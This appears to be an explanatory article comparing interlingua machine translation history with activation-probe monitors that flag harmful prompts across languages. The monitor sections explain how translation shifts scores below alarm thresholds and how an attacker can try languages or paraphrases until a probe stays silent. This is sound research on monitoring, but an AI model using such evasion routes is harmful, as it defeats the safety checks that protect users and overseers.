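# Interlingua machine translation and the monitoring of concepts across languages in AI models

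## What an interlingua is and what a concept monitor is

Interlingua machine translation translates text in two stages. A program first converts the source text into an interlingua, a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. A second program then writes the target text from that representation. Research groups in several countries built such systems between the 1960s and the 2000s, more often for research than for sale.

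A concept monitor is a newer invention, a detector attached to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It checks the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt and raises an alarm when they indicate a given concept. Here the concept is a harmful request, such as one for help building a weapon. Some AI safety researchers hope that one detector could catch harmful requests in every language, because a model may represent the same request in much the same way in English and Swahili. The model's internal numbers would then be an interlingua that nobody designed. People spent decades trying to design one, and their record helps in judging how reasonable this hope is.

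### Direct, transfer and interlingua translation

*Machine Translation* (Hutchins, 1995), a short history of the field, distinguishes three basic designs. The oldest is direct translation, in which the whole program is built for one pair of languages in one direction and analyses the source text no more than necessary. *Classical Machine Translation* (Neves, 2015) uses this design to translate "Mary didn't slap the green witch" into Portuguese. The program splits "didn't" into a past-tense marker and "not", then looks up each word in a bilingual dictionary, which gives "dar uma tapa em" for "slap". It then swaps the adjective and noun, because Portuguese puts the colour after the witch, and fixes the word endings to give "Maria não deu uma tapa na bruxa verde."

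Such a program does not analyze the sentence as a whole, so it fails when words have to move a long way. Its advantage is that it does not stop when it meets something it cannot handle, but passes it straight through to the output. The textbook chapter *Machine Translation Engines* (1994) shows output from a cheap commercial system of roughly this type, which translated a German bulletin about spoilt bathing fun as "impairments of the bath joke".

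Transfer translation parses the source sentence into a tree or a similar abstract form, uses rules for that language pair to convert the tree into one that suits the target language, and then turns the new tree into words. For example, French expresses "Sam likes London" as "Londres plaît à Sam", with London as the subject, so an English–French system needs a rule that exchanges subject and object whenever "like" becomes "plaire". If the analysis goes deeper and marks Sam as the one who has the experience and London as the thing experienced, that rule becomes unnecessary, because those roles are the same in both languages. *Machine Translation Engines* presents the interlingua as the end point of deepening the analysis, where no conversion rules remain. On that account, transfer and interlingua differ by degree, and a real system can fall somewhere between them.

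To translate the slapping sentence, an interlingua system first analyses its grammar, decides which sense of each word applies, and fills in a frame. In Neves's version the event is SLAPPING, the agent is MARY, the tense is past, the polarity is negative, and the theme (the thing acted on) is a WITCH, definite, with the colour green. The capitals mark concepts from an ontology, an organised inventory of concepts and the relations between them. The frame doesn't keep English word order or the auxiliary "did". The Portuguese generator works only from the frame. It expresses SLAPPING as "dar uma tapa em", puts the agent first and "não" before the verb, places the adjective after its noun, and inflects the words. A Japanese generator could start from the same frame and put the verb last. Nirenburg (1989) wrote in *New developments in knowledge-based machine translation* that the source and target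 languages are never in direct contact.

The practical argument for an interlingua is that it requires fewer modules when there are many languages. To translate among *n* languages in every direction, a transfer system needs a conversion module for each ordered pair, or *n*(*n* − 1) in total. An interlingua system needs only an analyser and a generator for each language, or 2*n*. For ten languages, that is 90 modules against 20. Adding an eleventh requires 20 more conversion modules in the transfer design and two more modules in the interlingua design. Hutchins applies the same formula to direct systems, where the two counts are equal at three languages and the interlingua system needs fewer modules from four upwards. Dillinger (2005), in the tutorial *Interlinguas & Semantic Roles*, extends the comparison to 153 languages, which require 23,256 components without an interlingua and 306 with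 one.

The figure of 90 counts only the conversion modules. Transfer systems also need an analyser and a generator for each language, which brings the total for ten languages to 110. If the conversion rules worked in both directions, 45 conversion modules would be enough instead of 90, though *Machine Translation Engines* expresses doubt that they always can. Neither correction changes the argument. The count also leaves out how hard each module is to write. Hutchins notes that the interlingua itself becomes far more complex, and that the analyser has to resolve every ambiguity in the source text, because some target language may depend on the answer. A transfer system can leave an ambiguity unresolved if both of its languages share it. It was disputed from early on whether a representation neutral between all languages could exist at all.

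### Activations, directions and probes

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. These are set during training, mostly by practice at predicting the next token, or piece of text. A token may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and the same text can take many more tokens in one language than in another. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that for each word of an English original, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses 1.07 tokens for the Mandarin translation and 8.19 for the Telugu translation.

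The tokens pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a new list of numbers for every token, drawing on that token and the ones before it. These lists are called activations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per list, so a prompt of twenty tokens produces about two million numbers before the model begins its reply. Many detectors use only the list for the last token of the prompt, because only that list can draw on the whole prompt. Others average the lists for all the tokens or learn which tokens to weight more heavily.

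It helps to treat each list as the coordinates of a point. If harmful prompts tend to land in one region and harmless prompts in another, a line from the second region to the first is a direction for harmfulness. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use the standard recipe. They average the activations of many harmful prompts to get a point μ_H, average those of harmless prompts to get μ_N, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

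*v* = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A new prompt with activations *h* gets the score *s* = *h* · *v*, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In an invented two-dimensional example, the harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (1, −1). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average then scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2.

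A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. The usual kind is logistic regression, and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives it in the form

*p*(unsafe) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is again a direction, but it is fitted to separate the training examples as well as possible instead of being computed from two averages. The number *b* shifts the score, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

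To turn a score into an alarm, somebody has to choose a threshold, and that choice is separate from the direction. In the invented example, a natural threshold is 2.3, halfway between the averages of the two groups. Suppose that in another language every prompt, harmful or not, scores 3 points lower. A typical harmful prompt then scores 1.8 and raises no alarm, even though the direction separates the two groups as well as before.

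This failure does not affect the AUROC, the most common measure of a detector. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, which stays the same if 3 is subtracted from every score. The problem can also arise within a single language. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

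A monitor can also have a high AUROC and still work poorly as an alarm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that might lead to serious harm. Their best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data. Yet at a threshold that held the false-alarm rate to 1%, it found only 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best full language model they tried as a monitor. At those rates, if 1,000 of a million prompts were harmful, the probe would catch 430 of them and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 24 would be right. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute.

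The reason to use concept monitors is that they need little extra compute. They read activations that the model has to compute anyway, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that they use six orders of magnitude less compute than a separate language-model monitor.

### From English to another language

Balani and Panda's experiment shows how researchers test whether a probe crosses languages. In outline it runs as follows.

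1. They collect 450 English prompts, 200 labelled harmful and 250 labelled harmless.
2. They run each prompt through the model once, without letting it reply, and store the activations of the last prompt token at every layer.
3. At each layer they fit a logistic regression to the English activations. With 450 examples and 3,584 numbers apiece, a probe can separate its own training examples by luck, so they score English on prompts held out of the fitting. They keep the layer with the best English AUROC.
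4. They translate all the prompts into nine languages with NLLB-200, a machine translation model, and run the translations through the same language model.
5. They apply the English probe to the new activations with its weights unchanged and compute an AUROC for each language.

The probe is never trained on examples in the other language, so any success in step 5 must come from something the activations share across languages. A failure is harder to interpret because the cause may be the probe, the language model, or the machine translation that supplied the test prompts. Balani and Panda check the translation by translating the prompts back into English.

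The hope behind such experiments is that a model's middle layers place an English request and its translation at nearly the same point, or at least at points with nearly the same score along the harmfulness direction. A detector fitted in English would then treat the two alike, whatever language each was in. The strongest version of this hope covers any surface form, meaning any wording, script or encoding of the request. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, aim to detect harmful prompts "regardless of their language or modality", where modality means text, image or sound. They first look for the layer that comes closest to an interlingua. For each layer, they compute how similar the activations of an English sentence are to those of its translation, subtract the similarity between sentences that are not translations of each other, and keep the layer with the largest difference.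 They then train a small classifier on that layer's activations, using about half of their languages rather than English alone.

Even if the English direction doesn't transfer fully to Swahili, it might still rank Swahili prompts correctly and only need a new threshold, which could be set with a few labelled Swahili examples. That would still be useful, but it requires having those examples and knowing that the prompt is in Swahili.

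Monitors are needed because models can fail to refuse harmful requests, especially in languages with little training text. Aziz and colleagues found that three models refused only 43.9% of harmful requests in these languages, compared with 87.9% in languages with plenty of training text. But a monitor helps only if the model's activations hold information that its refusals don't already reflect. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) identifies this as one of two claims that such monitors depend on. The other is that a large model's activations hold more information about a prompt than an ordinary text classifier could extract.

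### The two enterprises side by side

Attaching a classifier to an interlingua is an old idea. Nirenburg remarked in 1989 that the interlingua text could go to a program that sorts the input into categories, rather than to the generator. Dillinger's tutorial lists REFLEX, a programme planned for 2004 to 2007, whose goal was a language-neutral representation that would let analytic software work without language-specific parts. A concept monitor has much the same layout, with a trained network in place of the analyser.

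| Interlingua translation | Concept monitor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, which turns source text into the interlingua | The model's early layers | Linguists wrote the analyser; training produced the layers |
| The interlingua text, a frame of named concepts and roles | Activations in a middle layer | A person can read the frame; the activations need a probe |
| The ontology | The set of labels, often only "harmful" and "harmless" | Hundreds or thousands of concepts against two |
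| Generation of the target text | The late layers, which prepare the reply | The monitor does not need this part |

The rows about layers are based on a common picture of multilingual models, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), in which early layers convert words and grammar into language-independent meaning, middle layers process that meaning, and late layers put it back into a language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports distances consistent with this picture, with languages far apart in the first and last few layers and closer together in between. The picture is too simple, though, because information about the language is still present near the middle of the model. In one 32-layer model, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) identified the language of a text with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. This need not hurt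 a monitor, as long as harmfulness and language vary along different directions.

Monitoring a concept is in some ways easier than translating through an interlingua. An interlingua must preserve everything that any target language might express. Nirenburg's system for computer installation manuals, for example, needed about a thousand concepts. A monitor needs only one distinction, although people still have to agree on where to draw the line. The label also covers only what a text asks for, not whether its author intends harm, and researchers have seldom tested monitors on intent.

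A monitor's job is harder in other ways. Builders of translation systems could narrow the subject matter, or have writers use a controlled language, which restricts a natural language's vocabulary and grammar so that each sentence has one reading. A monitor has to take whatever users type, and some of them are trying to get past it. A bilingual reader can spot the wrong translation that results from a wrong frame, but a harmful prompt that scores below the monitor's threshold produces no alarm and nothing to inspect.

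The evidence therefore has to show whether a probe's score depends on the request itself or only on the usual wording of such requests in the training language. It also has to show whether the score stays on the correct side of the threshold when the language, script or encoding changes.

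## Arguments for and against a language-neutral meaning

A monitor can recognize the same request in two languages only if its probe can detect something that the two versions have in common. The best-known early argument that a text and its translation have something in common is in a memorandum on computer translation that Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent to about two hundred acquaintances in July 1949.

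In *Translation*, Weaver (1949) tells a wartime story about a mathematician who wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish, dropped the special marks from the letters, and enciphered it as a column of five-digit numbers. By the next day, a colleague had recovered the text without knowing Turkish or even knowing that the message was in Turkish. Weaver concluded that languages share statistical regularities, and he guessed that they also share something deeper. He compared speakers of different languages to people shouting to one another from tall closed towers that share a basement. He suggested that translating from Chinese to Arabic might mean going down to "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language" and then up into the other tower.

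The story does not fully support Weaver's conclusion. The colleague recovered a string of Turkish letters but thought he had failed, because he could not tell what they meant. Weaver also argued that all people have similar brains, speech organs and basic needs, and he cited the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had told him of common logical structures in very different languages. Reichenbach promised to send the material but never did. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician Weaver most hoped to interest, replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for mechanical translation to look hopeful.

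### Convergence between neural networks

The modern argument for a language-neutral meaning is supported by measurements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of the world. A photograph and its caption derive from the same scene, so a network that learns well from photographs and another that learns well from text should organize their representations of scenes in similar ways.

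To test this, Huh and colleagues took pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours, the pictures whose representations lay closest to it in a vision model. They did the same for its caption in a language model and counted how many neighbours matched. If each list has ten neighbours and four match, the overlap is 0.4. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, and among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues argue that this happens because every extra task rules out some ways of representing the data, so a model that can do many tasks has few ways left. They acknowledge that networks that receive different information may never reach the same representation. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

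Part of the measured convergence was an artefact of model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores rise when models get wider or deeper, even if the representations are unrelated. Wider models use more numbers to represent each item, which raises chance similarity on many measures, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to search for a good match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and counting only the similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. Most of the convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. Agreement remained on which items are near neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

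*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds convergence in structure rather than in geometry. The matter isn't settled, since *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts four studies that applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions. More fundamentally, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may come from accidental correlations, which become easier to find as the space of possible correlations grows.

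There is decent evidence for a partly shared structure but much weaker evidence for a shared geometry. A probe depends on geometry because its direction and threshold are fixed, and two sets of points can have the same neighbours but lie in quite different places. Most of this research compares separate networks, however, whereas a monitor is applied to a single network that learned all its languages together. Learning them together should help, but such a network still keeps information about the language, and according to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), the alignment is weaker for languages with little training text.

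### Quine's rival dictionaries

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that sentences have no unique meaning for a translation to preserve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his argument with the example of a translator among people whose language is entirely unknown to her. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit". She tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of rabbits and other animals and noting when people agree. But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a second translator who writes "undetached rabbit part" will get the same answers every time. The first translator could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the answer wouldn't help, because the phrase she takes for "is the same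 as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

Quine held that the facts about meaning are facts about observable behaviour. Since behaviour fits both dictionaries, he concluded that no fact makes one correct and the other wrong. A second argument extends this to whole sentences. Two theories of the world can agree on every observation but differ in their other claims, and a translator could attribute either to the speaker.

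Noam Chomsky objected that theories go beyond the evidence in every science, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that the choice of translation remains undetermined even after one has settled on a complete theory of nature. Other critics found Quine's conclusion unacceptable because it also applies to a speaker's own language, so that people would have no determinate meaning in mind when they speak. Quine did not deny that translation works in practice. Translators choose "rabbit" because they assume that the speaker sees the world much as they do.

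So the fact that language models translate well does not refute him. The models are relevant to the narrower question of whether a learner given two languages and no dictionary will match them up in the intended way. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, tested this with a tiny bilingual model. Each language had its own symbols for the numbers 0 to 112, and nothing in the training data linked the two sets. The model learned addition in both languages, with sums that wrap round at 113 as hours wrap round at 12.

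Addition alone cannot fix which symbol stands for which number. If someone doubles every number, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. In general, let σ relabel the numbers that go into an operation *f*, and let τ relabel its answers. The relabelling preserves the task if, for all *a* and *b*,

τ(*f*(*a*, *b*)) = *f*(σ(*a*), σ(*b*))

For addition, the solutions are σ(*x*) = *kx* + δ and τ(*x*) = *kx* + 2δ, with 112 choices of *k* and 113 of δ. This gives 12,656 possible dictionaries, all consistent with every sum. Models trained on addition alone did not align the two languages' numbers. The cosine similarity between the two languages' representations of the same answer averaged 0.015, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

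Riemenschneider and Frank then added the task of picking the larger of two numbers. Doubling no longer works, because 60 is larger than 50, but 60 doubles to 120, which wraps round to 7, while 50 doubles to 100. Only the relabelling that leaves every number unchanged preserves both tasks, and the similarity rose to 0.843. Subtraction had an intermediate effect. Equations such as 5 − 5 = 0 identify zero but leave the other numbers interchangeable, and the models aligned only zero.

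This weakens a practical worry that one might take from Quine, that words could be matched across languages in countless ways with no basis for choosing between them. If the world has enough structure, a learner can find the intended matching without a dictionary. This does not affect Quine's philosophical claim, which is about all possible evidence. Numbers also have an order that everybody accepts, and it is much less clear that harm has relations as firm as that. One also can't safely infer a shared meaning from a shared space, because with addition alone, the answers in both languages occupied almost the same small set of dimensions and still did not correspond.

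A version of the gavagai problem applies to probes. If every harmful prompt in a probe's training set also contains alarming words, researchers cannot tell from that data whether the probe detects the harm or the words. But unlike a rabbit and its attached parts, harm and alarming words can occur separately. Researchers can therefore test whether the probe flags hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that look harmful. Two interpretations of the probe that matched on every possible prompt would be equally good for monitoring.

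### Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) made the most influential case that machines could not translate as well as people, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

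Weaver suggested that a machine could settle the sense of any word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge to the text. A machine would need "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought hardly deserved discussion. It would also have to draw inferences as well as store facts, because someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. Masterman (1959), who led a language research group in Cambridge, contested the argument before the 1960 version appeared. She took three of his sentences, proposed to deal with whatever they had in common, and set a more modest goal of "reasonably idiomatic" translation.

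Language models have weakened this objection more than any other in this section. Bar-Hillel was right that choosing a word's sense takes knowledge of the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could have that knowledge. A model learns a vast number of facts about sizes, uses and customs by predicting text, without anyone having to write them into an encyclopedia for it. Its activations for each word depend on those facts and on the surrounding text. Current models handle sentences like his easily, although the pen sentence itself is now a poor test because so many textbooks print it. Weaver's view that the problem was fundamentally statistical looks much better than it did in 1960.

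Part of Bar-Hillel's argument still applies. A probe can only detect what the model represents. If the model handles a language badly, it may represent the wrong sense of a word, and the probe will then score the wrong request. Bar-Hillel also conceded that sentences like his example might not occur even once in a whole article, but said that as long as they occurred sometimes, a person would have to check the output. He expected the last fifth of the ambiguities to take many times as much effort as the rest, and the same may well be true of monitors.

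### Divergences and mismatches

Even a translator with unlimited knowledge has to deal with differences in how languages package information. In the early 1990s, the computational linguist Bonnie Dorr distinguished divergences from mismatches. In a divergence, two languages give the same information in different structures. For example, "I am hungry" in German is "Ich habe Hunger", literally "I have hunger". "I like eating" becomes "Ich esse gern", literally "I eat gladly", with an adverb in place of the English verb "like". Other divergences are the Portuguese phrase for "slap" in the previous section, which uses a verb and a noun where English uses one verb, and the exchange of subject and object between "like" and "plaire".

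Interlinguas handle divergences between languages well because the generator does not use the structure of the source sentence. Language models have made divergences a minor problem for languages with plenty of training text.

In a mismatch, the two languages give different information. A French speaker calls a river a "fleuve" if it flows into the sea and, in careful usage, a "rivière" if it flows into another river. English "river" doesn't specify which. A translator can work it out from general knowledge in "the Seine is a beautiful river", but may have no way to tell in "she swam in the river". Hovy and Nirenburg (1992), in *Approximating an Interlingua in a Principled Way*, give several examples that fit this category. Arabic and Hebrew distinguish two of a thing from more than two. Japanese has far more grades of politeness than English. In Mixtec, a language of Mexico, the translation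 of "on" varies widely with the shape of the lower object, among other things.

Better models do not remove mismatches, because no analysis can recover a detail that the author left out of the sentence. A model can only guess the detail, though often correctly.

### Independence and neutrality

Hovy and Nirenburg met this problem in Pangloss, a joint translation project of three American research groups. They distinguished a language-independent representation from a language-neutral one. A language-independent interlingua would describe the world directly, without the distinctions made by any particular language. They considered this a worthy ideal but doubted that anyone could reach it, because the people who choose the concepts have languages of their own. The Dani of New Guinea, for example, have only two colour terms and would be unlikely to organise an ontology around three primary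 colours.

Under Hovy and Nirenburg's criterion, a language-neutral interlingua should have an ontology just powerful enough to represent the distinctions required to analyse the source languages and generate the target languages in the given subject areas. Such an interlingua is neutral only relative to a particular set of languages and a task, and may no longer be neutral if a language is added.

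One proposal was to build the ontology one language at a time. When the builders add a language, they compare its categories with the existing ones. Some are identical. Others are finer, such as the Japanese grades of politeness, and become subdivisions. Others are harder to fit because they cut across existing categories. If English divides objects into countable and uncountable, and the new language divides them into tall, thin objects and all others, the builders may need four categories where they had two. They can also decide that a distinction isn't worth including. If only Arabic and Hebrew need the category "exactly two", the ontology can omit it, and the generators for those languages can infer it, use a default or ask a person.

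Pangloss had just begun when they described this plan, but there was some early encouragement. The three groups' existing inventories, of about 150 to 190 items each, differed little at the most abstract level except in the names of the items.

A monitor needs neutrality in this weaker sense. Whatever else a model's activations contain, they must distinguish harmful from harmless requests in every language people use with the model. A claim that a monitor is neutral should therefore come with a list of languages, as it did for Pangloss.

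### What has to stay constant

An interlingua has to preserve anything a target language might express, but a monitor only sorts prompts into two groups and can ignore all differences within each group. The monitor therefore has to put an English request and its Swahili translation in the same group, even if their activations differ.

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, give this idea a formal statement. They group a prompt with its translations and paraphrases and call the group a semantic fiber. People decide which prompts belong together before they look at the model. For a prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*), a direction *u* and a threshold *t*, the margin is

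*M*(*x*) = *u* · *h*(*x*) − *t*

and the alarm sounds when *M*(*x*) is above zero. Two prompts *x* and *x*′ from the same fiber can then satisfy either of two conditions:

- Margin invariance: *M*(*x*) = *M*(*x*′).
- Decision invariance: *M*(*x*) and *M*(*x*′) are both above zero, or neither is.

Margin invariance guarantees decision invariance, but not the reverse, because a score can change without crossing the threshold. The dangerous failure occurs when an English prompt raises the alarm but its translation does not.

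The margin stays exactly constant if *u* is at right angles to every difference between the activations of prompts in the fiber. The activations can still be far apart, as the invented example from the previous section shows. There the direction was (0.6, 0.8), the threshold was 2.3, and a typical harmful prompt at (4, 3) scored 4.8. If translation moves that prompt to (8, 0), a distance of 5, the score is still 4.8. If translation into another language moves it to (1, 1.5), a distance of only about 3.4, the score drops to 1.8, which is below the threshold, so the alarm doesn't go off.

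Ahnouch and Elaachak saw the same effect in artificial data. They made every change of language move the activations by the same distance and varied only how those movements were oriented relative to the safety direction. Depending on the orientation, 0%, 1.5% or 30.7% of cases raised an alarm in English but not in the other language. Closeness between translations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a monitor to work, so the convergence research, which measures overall similarity, cannot settle whether one will.

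The weaker demand may still be hard to meet. If a probe picks up language differences that another direction would avoid, a better probe solves the problem. But if the harmfulness signal lies entirely within the dimensions along which languages differ, no linear probe can keep the signal while ignoring language. In an intermediate case, a suitable direction exists, but so little of the signal is free of language differences that the probe has to amplify it enormously, along with the noise. In the artificial data, an exactly invariant probe reached 99.99% accuracy under good conditions but 52.16%, little better than guessing, when it had to amplify the signal this much. The original probe's scores were identical in both cases.

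Ahnouch and Elaachak also found the intermediate case in a real network, a multilingual encoder that turns each sentence into 384 numbers. They used 300 sentences with professional translations. The translations differed along about 221 dimensions, and the direction they wanted to keep constant lay almost entirely within those dimensions. An exactly invariant probe was useless on new sentences. A compromise reduced the average drift in the score by 7% in the four languages they had examined and by 13% in three they had held back. The results show that keeping one score constant across translations can be difficult even when the encoder has hundreds of dimensions. They are evidence about geometry and not about detecting harm, because the sentences were ordinary news and the score measured similarity to a harmless query.

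Mismatches between languages can also change a monitor's verdict even when the translation is good. "How do I take drugs across the border?" could come from a smuggler or from a traveller with a prescription. A French translator will probably have to choose between "drogue", which suggests illegal drugs, and "médicament", which means medicine. The two French versions deserve different verdicts, and the English one arguably isn't equivalent to either. People have to decide which prompts should count as equivalent here, because no property of the activations can determine it.

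### Rare alarms, chosen inputs and missing intent

A monitor needs to preserve less meaning than a translator does, but it may have to do so more reliably. Weaver was content with a translation process that would produce a known percentage of errors, and readers of a technical manual can tolerate an occasional clumsy sentence. Harmful requests are so rare that only about one alarm in 24 was right in the previous section's example. Suppose that a change of language raises that probe's false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% and alters nothing else. Accuracy on harmless prompts falls only from 99% to 97%, which would look respectable in most tests of translation, but now only one alarm in 71 is right.

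Someone trying to get past a monitor can also try one language or paraphrase after another until the score falls below the threshold, so the monitor has to be judged by its worst case among sentences with the same meaning, not by its average. Someone who writes a manual generally wants readers to understand it and has no reason to look for sentences that the system mistranslates. Bar-Hillel warned that an ad hoc fix for one sentence would fail on the next example, and an attacker will search for that example.

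Ahnouch and Elaachak's framework gives a worst-case guarantee, but only for the changes included in the calculation. If a prompt's margin is 2.5 and no permitted change can lower the score by more than 2, the alarm is certain to sound. If some permitted change can lower it by 3, the alarm can fail. A broad mathematical description of the changes may include movements that no real prompt produces, which makes the monitor look worse than it is, while a list of tested translations will miss whatever the attacker invents. The monitor still has only one distinction to preserve, but an attacker removes much of its advantage over the translator because it has to preserve that distinction across every wording somebody might try.

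No improvement in the representation of meaning can distinguish two writers who enter the same text with different intentions. A nurse and a poisoner, for example, may type exactly the same question about a lethal dose. If the preceding text is also the same, the model computes the same activations for both, and every probe gives both the same score. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the much stronger claim that speakers' intentions and other attitudes are needed to fix the correct interpretation of any expression. Many philosophers would reject that claim, but even if the question has the same ordinary meaning whoever writes it, that meaning doesn't distinguish the nurse from the poisoner. Designers of translation systems could often ignore intent, and those of KANT, a system for technical manuals, left speaker intentions out of their interlingua.

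Ahnouch and Elaachak define their fibers by "safety-relevant intent", a term that suggests more than a detector of this kind can do. If earlier messages reveal what somebody is planning, a monitor that reads the whole conversation can use them. Otherwise, it can only recognise the request, in whatever language it is written, and some other check must establish who is asking.

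## What the builders of interlingua systems reported

Several teams tried to build the interlingua that Weaver had imagined and Bar-Hillel had argued against. Case reports, mostly by people who worked on the systems, describe what the teams built, what they had to restrict to make it work, and why they changed their approach or stopped. The reports seldom compare an interlingua with another design on equal terms.

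### CETA's hybrid pivot

Bernard Vauquois, a mathematician and astronomer by training, led the Centre d'Études pour la Traduction Automatique (CETA) in Grenoble from 1961 to 1971. The centre's early Paris branch collapsed after the branch's director decided that the obstacles to machine translation were insurmountable and resigned, but Vauquois carried on. His colleague Boitet describes his work in detail in *Bernard Vauquois' contribution to the theory and practice of building MT systems*.

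French researchers called an interlingua a pivot. CETA's pivot was a hybrid because its relations, such as agent, cause and consequence, and its markers of time were meant to hold for any language, while its nouns and verbs came from a natural language. The analyser turned a Russian sentence into this hybrid structure. The system then looked up the French words in a bilingual dictionary and used the context in the structure to choose among possible equivalents. A universal vocabulary would have removed the need for a separate dictionary for each language pair, but Boitet considers such a vocabulary difficult and costly to build.

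*Current State and Future Outlook of the Research at GETA* (Boitet, 1987) reports that the Russian–French system used more than a million words of text for development and more than 400,000 for evaluation. When Boitet first saw its translations in October 1970, he found them so good that he was tempted to look for another area of research. Twenty-five years later, *Factors for success (and failure) in Machine Translation* (Boitet, 1995) still rated them considerably better than the Russian–English output of any other system of the period.

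Vauquois nevertheless gave up the pivot in the 1970s. One reason was what Boitet calls the all-or-nothing problem. The generator needed a correct set of semantic relations, which are the hardest thing for an analyser to find. If the analyser did not find them, the system could not use the pivot and translated the sentence word for word instead, a fallback Boitet describes as comfortable for the builders but not for the users.

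The problem gets worse with longer passages. Vauquois wanted to translate whole paragraphs at once, because the meaning of a pronoun or the right choice of tense often depends on an earlier sentence. If an analyser succeeds on 90% of sentences and its failures are independent, it will succeed on only about 35% of ten-sentence paragraphs.

CETA was more likely to fail because it settled the grammatical structure of a sentence before computing the semantic relations, which the structure often depends on. In Boitet's example, "He types on a computer on his desk on weekdays," the three phrases with "on" look alike, and a program needs information about computers, desks and weekdays to determine what each one modifies.

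The other reason for giving up the pivot was that it erased every trace of how the original sentence was phrased. A good French translation of "Many equations are solved by iteration" is "Beaucoup d'équations se résolvent par itération", literally "many equations solve themselves by iteration". Translators produce it with a rule of thumb that an English passive can become a French reflexive in certain contexts. A pivot that keeps only the semantic relations records that the equations are the thing solved and iteration is the method, but not that the English was passive, so the rule cannot be applied. The generator can still produce a correct French sentence, but it cannot match the style of the original. Boitet even says that the results are not really translations. He adds that no satisfactory universal description of tense, modality and aspect existed, so a system had to treat these by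 comparing particular languages.

A less rigid program could avoid the all-or-nothing failure, and Vauquois soon designed one. But the loss of surface expression is inherent in an interlingua, because a representation that records the English passive is to that extent no longer neutral between languages.

In the new design, each text had a single tree with labels at several levels, from grammatical categories up to semantic relations. If the analysis of a phrase failed at the top level, the system translated that phrase from the next level down, without affecting the rest of the sentence. Boitet compares the lower levels to a safety net. The tree also kept enough of the original form that the translation could follow it where desirable. The drawback was a return to transfer, which requires rules for each pair of languages. By 1987 Boitet was calling an unambiguous grammar for a pivot "an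 illusion" and a complete vocabulary for one "an impossibility".

### Controlled writing in TITUS and KANT

According to Boitet, TITUS was the only translation system before 1980 with a pure pivot, which used language-independent symbols for words as well as for grammar. The French textile institute used it for many years to translate abstracts of articles about textiles. TITUS avoided CETA's problems by requiring people to write the abstracts in a severely controlled language that allowed no ambiguity. They entered their text interactively.

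KANT, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, applied the same approach on a much larger scale. In *KANT*, Mitamura, Nyberg and Carbonell describe its main application, an eleven-language system for the heavy machinery maker Caterpillar. Caterpillar's writers produced manuals in controlled English, and KANT converted each sentence into a frame of concepts, from which it generated sentences in the other languages.

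The Caterpillar system translated only from English, which weakens the usual argument that an interlingua needs fewer modules. A transfer system needs ten conversion modules to translate from one language into ten others, compared with 110 to translate in every direction among all eleven. Because its input was always English, the Caterpillar system also never had to produce the same frame for a French sentence and its English equivalent.

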